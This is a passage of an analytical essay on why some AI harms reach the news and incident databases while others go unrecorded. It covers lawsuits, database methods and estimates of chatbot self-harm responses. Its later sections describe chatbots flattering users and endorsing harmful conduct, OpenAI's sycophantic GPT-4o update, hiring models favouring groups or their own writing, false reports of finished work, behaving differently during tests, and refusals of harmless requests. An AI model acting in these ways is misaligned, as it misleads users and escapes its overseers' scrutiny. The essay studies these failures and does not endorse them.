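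The lawsuits filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 help to separate the effect of naming a victim from the effect of a lawsuit. Eight American states sued that day, mainly over allegedly unfounded claims that OpenAI's products were safe, and so did the Habibs and three other private plaintiffs. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' suits may have attracted the most headlines, although the private ones centred on individual victims. This suggests that an official source with a document can attract more coverage than a named victim with one. It doesn't show that names add nothing, because state attorneys general are powerful, and power is itself a news value.

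The states may have sued out of concern for children, but they also complained about failures that have no sympathetic victim. Their suits mention flattery by OpenAI's models and AI agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

The second comparison is with a case that had neither a named victim nor a lawsuit. Around the time of the Wan suit, a woman wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had told her mother, who was dying of colon cancer, that she probably had years to live. She said the false hope had delayed her journey home, and that by the time she arrived her mother seldom recognised her. The account spread to X and caused outrage, though some readers doubted that it was true. IBTimes UK covered it in *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left*, but could report only what the post alleged and how people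 had reacted, and filled out the story with the Wan lawsuit. In Wan's case, a reporter could ask her neurologist, cite the medical examiner and read the log. A name lets reporters check a story, which may matter more to a careful newspaper than how strongly the story moves readers.

### The New Jersey pictures

The New Jersey case in Richards and colleagues' study had a victim and very little else. In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had apparently used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Nobody recovered the images, so reporters had no artefact to examine, and at the time they could not say which program had produced them. There was no chat log either. (Newspapers could not have printed the pictures anyway.)

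Francesca Mani, who was 14, and her mother Dorota spoke to reporters under their own names. They criticised the school's response and campaigned for new laws. New Jersey made it a crime to produce or share such fakes in April 2025. The following month the United States adopted the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Other young people had also campaigned for federal legislation, so Mani's case was only part of the reason for it.

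The Westfield case shows that reporters don't need a log and a lawsuit if somebody credible will talk, which rules out a narrow version of the rival explanation. It helps less in deciding between sympathy and supply, because Mani was both an obviously blameless child and an articulate source who gave interviews for months. A better test would compare Westfield with schools where the same thing happened and the families stayed silent, but those families are hard to find.

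### Whose deaths get told

Kogut and Ritov warned that their victims were attractive young children from the same society as the donors, and that they would expect identifying a victim to have no effect if the victim did not arouse the feelings such children do. In an experiment by Majumder and colleagues, identifying a victim made no difference, but the victim's nationality seemed to matter. Some of the identified children had common American names and others had common Russian ones. The American participants said they would give $2.94 to a single American child and $2.58 to a single Russian child, and $2.80 to a group of eight American children and $2.22 to a group of eight Russian children. Only the difference for the groups of eight was clearly larger than chance.

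Researchers who study coverage of missing people have a record of the cases that journalists ignored, which is rare in studies of news. In 2016 the sociologist Zach Sommers compared online coverage of missing persons in the United States with the FBI's figures. Among those who got any coverage, Black people were under-represented and white women were over-represented. No comparable register exists of people whom chatbots have harmed, so a similar bias in AI news would be very hard to detect.

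It also matters whether readers blame the victim. Children seem innocent, but many readers will think that an adult who changes her medication on a chatbot's advice should have known better. When the story of the dying mother spread, some people blamed her for asking. This may especially disadvantage victims of sycophancy, because the record shows the model agreeing with what they appear to have wanted.

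Being first probably helps a victim get named more than being young does. The Volokh Conspiracy lists five wrongful death claims among the ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, on behalf of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Adam Raine was the youngest, but only by a year. The Hans India's *Parents sue OpenAI, allege ChatGPT urged daughter to stop epilepsy medication* names Raine in its summary of the earlier litigation but refers to the others, who sued together in November 2025, as "seven families". Mint also names only Raine. The 17-year-old also had a family and a complaint, but by then the story was no longer new. One victim can thus become the standard example of a class of failures, and reports may then mention later victims only as part of a total.

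Three of those seven plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, which in some cases led to a stay in a psychiatric hospital. People who survive such an episode can speak for themselves, but they may be ashamed to, and readers may doubt their account. I expect their cases to be much less visible than the deaths, even if they are much more common.

### Scandals and harms without a victim

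Many AI scandals, including Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis and Grok's praise of Hitler, had no victim whose injury a reporter could describe. The output was outrageous in itself, so readers didn't need a victim to sympathize with. In the Setzer, Raine and Wan cases, much of what the chatbots wrote was warm and supportive in tone, and it became shocking only when readers knew what had happened to the victims.

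Some harms have victims whom nobody can name, even in principle. IBTimes UK cites OpenAI's figure that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If a model were slightly too reassuring about symptoms, a few more of those people might put off seeing a doctor and die of something treatable. Each death would look like an ordinary one. The relatives would have no reason to search the phone, and if they did, they would find the kind of mildly optimistic answer that harms almost nobody who reads it. Statisticians might show how many deaths the model had caused, but not which ones. A news story about these deaths could not name a victim, whereas Rokia's letter could have used another hungry child's name.

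## How much AI harm does the news record miss?

If nobody finds out that a chatbot contributed to a death, no newspaper will report it, and it will probably never enter an incident database, because these draw mostly on news reports. Researchers estimating how often AI does harm often start from these databases anyway, because they have nothing better. The share of harm that the databases miss varies so much between kinds of harm that a single percentage would mean little. For one kind of fraud, the best-known database has about one entry for every 200 complaints to the FBI. For many other kinds of harm, there is no second source to compare it with.

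### How the two main databases find cases

McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database partly on aviation's shared archives of crashes and near misses, which have helped make flying so safe (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020). Those archives combine flight data with the findings of expert investigators. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in links, mainly to news articles, and on editors to decide which describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most contributors come across an article and submit it, although some also use keyword alerts and searches. The database held 1,460 incidents when that paper was written, more than twice the 657 that Agarwal and Nene counted in May 2024 (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025).

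Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents. One of them, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149 and also co-wrote the editors' guide. The eight most common sources, led by the *Guardian*, were all British or American.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm) and everything else. About 1,000 events a day enter this process, and the OECD says in one place that around 10 remain and in another that around 30 do. By 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

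The monitor lists about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, but it counts some of them more than once. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. A death, the lawsuit months afterwards and the settlement could become three incidents. The monitor also includes general articles about a problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three were left. They still think a database with double counting gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported.

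### Six places to lose a case

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages that an AI harm passes through to enter a database. The table applies these stages to a shocking chatbot reply and to a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. The second case is adapted from their example.

| Stage | What has to happen | Shocking chatbot reply | Biased credit score |
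|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can notice it | The user reads it immediately | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | Obvious from the chat window | Applicants may blame their income |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A screenshot | The lender has the scores and may delete them |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The user posts it | The lender has no reason to publish |
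| Capture | The database picks up the report | The English-language press covers it | At best, a local paper covers it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Only if somebody alleges harm | Difficult without a specific event |

Attribution here means only recognising that AI was at fault. Linking the failure to a particular model or company is a further step.

A case with a screenshot gets through several stages at once, because the person who saw the failure also has the record and can publish it. A family with a dead relative's phone is in a similar position, but the lender's customers have no record to publish.

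Losses at the six stages multiply. If each p is the chance that a case which has reached a stage also gets through it, then

share recorded = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, for illustration, that shocking chatbot replies have a 90% chance of passing each stage and biased credit scores have a 50% chance. The database would then include 53% of the chatbot cases and 1.6% of the credit cases. If both harms were equally common, it would contain 34 chatbot cases for every credit case, and a reader who took it at face value would conclude that chatbots were by far the greater problem.

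A single bad stage can keep almost all cases out of the record. If a case has a 90% chance of passing each of five stages and a 1% chance of passing the sixth, only 0.6% of cases get through, and perfecting the other five stages would raise that to 1%. More volunteers or better software at the capture stage would therefore do little to record harms that nobody detects.

Mengesha and colleagues describe which harms are more and less likely to enter the databases, though they do not estimate the actual chances. A sudden, dramatic and novel harm clearly caused by AI is the most likely to be included, especially if the victim is vocal, well resourced and English-speaking and the industry is regulated. Their examples are a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral and forces a company to make a statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Biased algorithms that end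 up in court have a moderate chance, as do failures that academic surveys uncover before the press does. Slow, subtle harms that affect many people a little have the lowest chance, above all in poor or remote places where nobody has to keep records and those responsible prefer to stay quiet.

These profiles are informed judgements, not measurements. They closely resemble the four-property hypothesis but add wealth, language and regulation, which can help a case enter the record even if the AI's output is dull.

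The scope stage can exclude a problem that reporters have covered. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that they can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. Editors must also check that the harm is more than ordinary friction and probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually excluded, as is a robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts itself down. If a worker had to cut the power instead, the case would count as a near miss.

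These rules keep out routine complaints, but they suit single events better than tendencies. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that two years after the database's launch, it had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria because the risk had not yet caused an event. Editors now classify such reports as "issues". Health advice that is slightly too reassuring would probably not qualify as an incident, even if it led to many deaths.

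### What a rising count means

The AI Incident Database more than doubled in about two years, but AI did not necessarily become twice as harmful. The count also depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which a given harm could have occurred:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded

This has the same form as the expected-stories model for viral screenshots, and a change in any of the three factors changes the count.

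Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because American operators must report certain crashes to a regulator, so the count does not depend on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles while the total nearly doubled. A headline about the total would be accurate, but a passenger weighing the risk of a ride would need the rate.

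Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to interpret than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database always records 1% of cases, twice as many entries means twice as many cases. But the share recorded probably rises when a subject becomes fashionable, because reporters look for more examples and victims are more likely to recognise what happened to them.

Fraud gives a rough idea of how much harm the news record can miss. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database about Americans who lost money to investment scams that used deepfakes. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, or about 210 for each entry. Research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.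 If that still holds, 4,400 complaints represent about 92,000 victims. The comparison is loose, because one entry may cover a scam with thousands of victims, and many victims will not know whether the scammers used AI.

Even a rough comparison is impossible for wrongful arrests after a false face match. The same search found six entries for 2024, and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, had documented two cases that year. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial-recognition searches over roughly five years, but nobody has a full count for state and local police, who run most searches. Mengesha and colleagues decline to estimate how many arrests were wrongful. Some of the people arrested may never have learned that police used facial recognition to identify them.

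### Chatbots and self-harm

The fullest attempt to compare the databases with an outside estimate concerns suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations a year involve an American user who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and gets an "undesired response", meaning that the chatbot encourages the thoughts or behavior or fails to discourage them.

One search of the AI Incident Database returned two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests, and three were general reports. A language model's estimate of how many instances of harm the entries covered rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the general reports, one of them about OpenAI's own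 figures on users with suicidal thoughts. A company that publishes such figures can therefore make its product look thousands of times more dangerous in a database than the product of a competitor that publishes none.

Mengesha and colleagues based their outside estimate on OpenAI's October 2025 statement that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They estimated the number of weekly American users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic, and the 18% of its users who live in the United States. That number rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. At 0.15%, about 51,000 people a week would have had such conversations at the start and 365,000 at the end, which adds up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

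They then used OpenAI's test results for successive versions of its default model, taking the share of undesired responses to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure), estimated | 4 million | 12 million |
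| Conversations with an undesired response, estimated | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses as a share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots handled such conversations much better in 2025, but more people received a bad response because use had tripled. On the same assumptions, undesired responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to around 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 125,000 in December, a drop that doesn't show in the yearly totals. The Raines and seven other families sued OpenAI between August and November, so anyone who relied on the news would have thought the problem was growing while, on this estimate, it was shrinking.

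The estimate depends most on the assumption that OpenAI's figures hold for other chatbots. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Platforms such as Character.AI have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users say instead of challenging it. If they respond worse than ChatGPT, the estimate is too low for teenagers, who dominate the news coverage.

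Other assumptions probably inflate the totals. OpenAI measured undesired responses in what it called "challenging" conversations, and chatbots presumably do better in ordinary ones. The figure of 243 million weekly users is also suspiciously high, since Mengesha and colleagues elsewhere put the number of American adults who use the internet at about 249 million. People who use several chatbots must have been counted more than once. The calculation also projects the 0.15% from October 2025 back over nearly two years and applies GPT-4o's test results to months before that model existed.

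The fall from 60% to 33% comes from OpenAI's own figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again, averaged over the year. The fall therefore shows that chatbots became safer only if OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. After allowing for errors in the inputs, they estimated only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. They left most of the remaining 31% unclassified.

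Dividing six by 4 million would also not give the share of harm that reached the database. Most people who received an undesired response presumably did not hurt themselves, whereas most of the individual cases in the databases involve real self-harm or death. Estimating the share would require knowing what fraction of undesired responses contributed to a serious injury, which nobody knows. If that fraction were one in 100,000, there would have been about 40 such injuries in 2025, and the six recorded cases would be 15% of them. If it were one in 1,000, there would have been about 4,000, and the six cases would be 0.15%.

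### Harms to children that never become an event

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor, and coded each for the main harm to the child. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation, often through fake images, accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79, and self-harm for 69.

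They warn that this ranking shows what surfaces in public reporting. Dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional difficulties are probably under-counted, because they build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. In one of their cases, by contrast, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. That story had a place, a date, a victim and an absurd detail. When a teenager gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, there is no single event to report.

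The warning is an inference, since Jiao and colleagues had no independent count of slow harms, but survey data make it plausible. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions, systems designed for conversations that feel personal. Regular use is not itself a harm, but the United States has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17. If one regular user in a thousand became dependent (an invented rate, for illustration), there would be about 10,000 cases in that country alone. The whole collection contains 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use.

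Two people coded each incident, and their agreement on the category of harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 1 is perfect) supports only tentative conclusions by the usual standard. That much disagreement could not explain the difference between 447 and 79. A more serious limitation is that every incident reached the collection through an adult, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. Jiao and colleagues point out that the collection contains no child's own account.

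### Which risks journalists write about

Newspapers do cover slow and diffuse risks, but usually as a general subject. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o listed the negative effects that each article mentioned and sorted them into categories. The table gives the results for the 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one negative effect.

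| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as mental health and over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

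An article can count in several rows. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles, although a job lost to automation rarely produces a quotable output or a screenshot. Content safety, which covers the sexual images common among the child incidents, appeared in only one article in twelve. The two collections differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a risk can be discussed often and still produce few recorded incidents. An article predicting mass unemployment, for example, describes no specific event, so it would not qualify as an incident in the AI Incident Database.

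News priorities also vary by region and outlet. Content safety appeared in 15.6% of articles from the Middle East and 6.2% of those from Asia. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). These differences are more likely to reflect what editors and readers care about than what AI systems did in each place. But Allaham and colleagues' data don't measure the harm itself, so they can't show which risks receive too little coverage.

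Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* grouped the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme can lose share without having fewer cases. If privacy accounted for 100 of 1,000 reports one year and 150 of 3,000 the next, its share would halve while the number of privacy reports rose by half.

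Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. They reported results for only six of their twelve categories of risk, because GPT-4o was not good enough at recognising the others. One omitted category covers poor performance, unsafe operation and interruptions of service, so their figures do not show how often newspapers write about AI systems that work badly.

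## Which alignment-relevant failures have none of these properties?

Some AI systems fail without giving anyone a reason to complain. A chatbot that flatters its users leaves them satisfied, and applicants whom a hiring model scores slightly too low get the same polite rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. Both failures are alignment-relevant because the system favours something it shouldn't, such as the user's approval over honest advice. But neither is likely to produce a shocking sentence, a telling screenshot, a public connection to one model or a victim a reporter can name.

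The table rates five such failures on the four properties. The ratings are judgements about a typical case, and unusual cases can differ.

| Failure | Quotable output | Self-contained excerpt | Attribution | Identifiable victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic advice | No, the reply sounds kind and sensible | Weak, readers need the other side of the story | Weak, the model's name is visible but the failure isn't | Rarely, the user is pleased |
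| Small preferences in ranking and selection | No, the output is a score or a rejection | No, the fault appears only in thousands of decisions | No, applicants seldom know which model judged them | No, nobody can tell which applicants lost out |
| Plausible errors and omissions in summaries | No, the text reads well | Weak, readers need the original beside it | Weak, few readers find the error | Rarely |
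| False reports of finished work | No, "all done" is an ordinary phrase | No, readers need the log of the work | Weak, users may blame their own instructions | Rarely, usually a developer who loses time |
| Different behaviour during tests | No, the answers given in tests look good | No, it takes a comparison of tests with real use | Weak, mostly specialists discuss it | No |

Only biased selection clearly lacks all four properties. Refusals of harmless requests and emotional dependence on a chatbot probably lack them too, although some refusals are silly enough to make a good screenshot.

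### Why nobody notices

Some faults show only across many outputs. If a score of 6 out of 10 comes up slightly too often, nobody can tell from a single output, just as nobody can tell from one throw that a die is loaded.

In other cases the output looks like success. The user hoped to see a supportive answer, a fluent summary or a message that the program now works, and that is what appears. The user could check the summary against the original or test the program, but most people ask for a summary because they don't want to read the original. If the output is usually good, checking it every time makes little sense, so the remaining errors get less scrutiny.

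Finally, the person harmed may never learn of the failure, because that person is not always the user. If a chatbot assures a man that he owes his sister no apology, the advice harms her too, but she never sees the conversation.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same failure. All three usually keep a failure from being detected, and detection is the first of the six stages of under-reporting.

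### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on sycophantic advice. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions or character. This is harder to check because there is no fact to look up.

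Researchers gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that these writers had, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

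The study's most quoted figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of actions and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models therefore endorsed about 58% of actions on the first reading and about 87% on the second, which the labels on the study's chart suggest is the right one. The Reddit comparison is also a little unfair to the models. The researchers picked posts that the community had condemned, so the human rate is zero and any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they used other people's judgements as the baseline.

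The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* quotes a typical reply. Someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. The top human answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Few people would bother to share a screenshot of that reply.

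Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference sycophancy made, in points on a seven-point scale.

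| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

These results did not clearly differ between warm and machine-like replies, or between participants told that a person had written the reply and those told that an AI had. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

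Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and often described the models that wrote them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This helps explain why users rarely complain about flattery.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer. They had tried neutral replies, but readers often took those as approval. The main outcomes were also self-reported beliefs and intentions, measured immediately after one conversation.

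Newer studies are less alarming. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make choices in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which the vast majority of surveyed experts had not expected. More sycophantic advice did this less, but the information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. These participants did not prefer the more sycophantic advice.

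These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether AI advice entrenches people's first inclinations, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI advice. Flattering advice may be worse than candid advice but still better than none. Subject matter may also explain part of the difference, since people probably want reassurance more after a quarrel than when making an economic choice.

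In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more sycophantic than human ones (5.68 against 4.81, d = 0.63), but they were no more confident in their decisions after talking to the AI. According to the paper's full title, neither kind of advice changed what people did when a reward depended on it.

Sycophancy could also have slow effects that don't show up in a single session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest were in a control group without an AI. People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). The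 difference was small and seemed to come mostly from feeling understood, not from greater certainty.

### When the flattery became quotable

Sycophancy did become a scandal once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted screenshots of it praising almost anything. In one widely shared exchange, it said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius. The BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken, 2025) reports that one user said ChatGPT told them it was proud of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

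OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

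Researchers had been publishing on sycophancy in language models since at least 2023, but the update made it strong enough to be funny. Reporters would have to explain what is wrong with a reply that calls a foolish plan "commendable", but anyone can laugh at one that calls excrement on a stick a work of genius. The screenshots gave reporters a quotable output, a self-contained excerpt and a clear attribution, and the story spread even though it had no named victim.

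A small change in a tendency can greatly change the number of absurd outputs. Suppose the amount of flattery in a model's replies follows a bell curve, and people share only replies at least four standard deviations above the usual average. About 3 replies in 100,000 would qualify. If an update raised the average by one standard deviation, about 135 in 100,000 would qualify, or 43 times as many. Withdrawing the update would reverse the increase and end the news coverage, but the average reply would still be as flattering as it was before the update, a level that had drawn no coverage.

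OpenAI withdrew the update by reverting to an earlier version of GPT-4o, so any milder sycophancy in that version returned. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a good deal of sycophancy remained across the industry. According to The Decoder, the 11 models they tested included GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than three months after the withdrawal. The 51% figure is an average over all 11 models, so it does not show how much OpenAI's models had improved. Conlon and Schwardmann found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time.

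ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report, says OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment directly on the study by Cheng and colleagues but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Both companies have a commercial reason not to reduce it too far, because the study's participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

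### A gap of three points

A hiring model's preferences are even harder to see than flattery, because the people it judges don't talk to it. Suppose an employer's screening model accepts 50% of applicants from one group and 47% of equally qualified applicants from another. A standard formula gives the number of applications an investigator would need from each group to detect the difference:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

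Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, 0.50 and 0.47. A z₁ of 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference (5% significance), and a z₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With these values, the investigator needs about 4,350 applications per group, or 8,700 in all. Smaller gaps require far more, and a gap of one point would need about 39,000 per group.

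An employer with 100 applicants from each group would have about a 7% chance of getting a statistically significant result, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if the model were fair. In about a third of such hiring rounds, the disadvantaged group would do as well as the other or better. The gap would also pass a common rule of thumb in American employment law, because the disadvantaged group's selection rate is 94% of the other group's, and the rule flags only rates below 80%.

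No single applicant could see the difference. Of every 100 applicants in the disadvantaged group, the model rejects 53, and 50 of those would have been rejected without the bias. Each rejected applicant therefore has about a 6% chance of having lost out because of the bias. A reporter looking for a victim couldn't tell from the rejections which three people it had affected.

Tests do find gaps of about this size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models accepted applications that differed in the applicant's gender. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten others favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, with Claude 3 Haiku showing the largest gap, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. With a gap of 1.92 points, these counts imply about 48,000 pairs, so the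 model treated the man and the woman alike in about 95% of them. Somebody who tried a dozen pairs would probably conclude that the model was fair.

Even a large audit can miss a preference if it groups people too broadly. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model's scores gave Black women a 1.7-point better chance of being hired than white men with similar qualifications, and Black men a 1.4-point worse chance. An auditor who compared all Black applicants with white men would have found almost no difference, because the two gaps nearly cancel out.

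There may also be no failure to find. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Whether the model rated applications one at a time or ranked them against each other mattered about as much as the names did, so an employer who changes the format of a prompt could unknowingly introduce or remove a preference.

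### Models that favour machine-written text

Auditors know to look for race and gender bias, but models also seem to favour text written by a language model, which few applicants would suspect. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between comparable items, one described by a language model and the other by a person. On average, the models chose the machine-described item more often than human judges did. The human judges provided a baseline, since the machine's descriptions might simply have been better.

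*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated the effect on applicants. The researchers made two versions of each candidate's résumé with the same substance, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the screening model. On average across three screening models, applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the type of job.

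But when most applicants use AI, it is more useful to compare one model's writing with another's. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job, using real CVs and job descriptions. Nine of those models then scored the candidates in a total of 414,000 evaluations. Every model wrote a letter for every candidate, so any consistent difference in scores between the models that wrote the letters had to come from the letters rather than the candidates.

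When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above their own average on a ten-point scale, and those by Llama-3.1-8B 0.53 points below it. Once they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. That is small compared with the average gap of 2.25 points between strong and moderate candidates when the evaluators saw the CV alone. Several models still gave their own letters extra points, up to 0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially none.

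Pagan and colleagues then gave strong candidates letters written by one model and moderate candidates letters written by another. In the worst combination, this pushed about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones. The letters that did worst with the evaluators came from two small models that people can run free on a laptop, so the applicants most likely to lose out were those who didn't pay for a subscription. They would have had no reason to suspect their letters, which were about as formal and positive as everyone else's and nearly as long.

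These were simulations, and no employer rejected anyone because of them. How much such preferences matter in practice depends on how many employers let a model decide by itself and how much weight they give the letter.

### Summaries that read well

A summary can mislead by leaving something out, and a screenshot of the summary can't show what is missing. Somebody has to compare it with the original to notice the omission, and few people who ask for a summary read the original.

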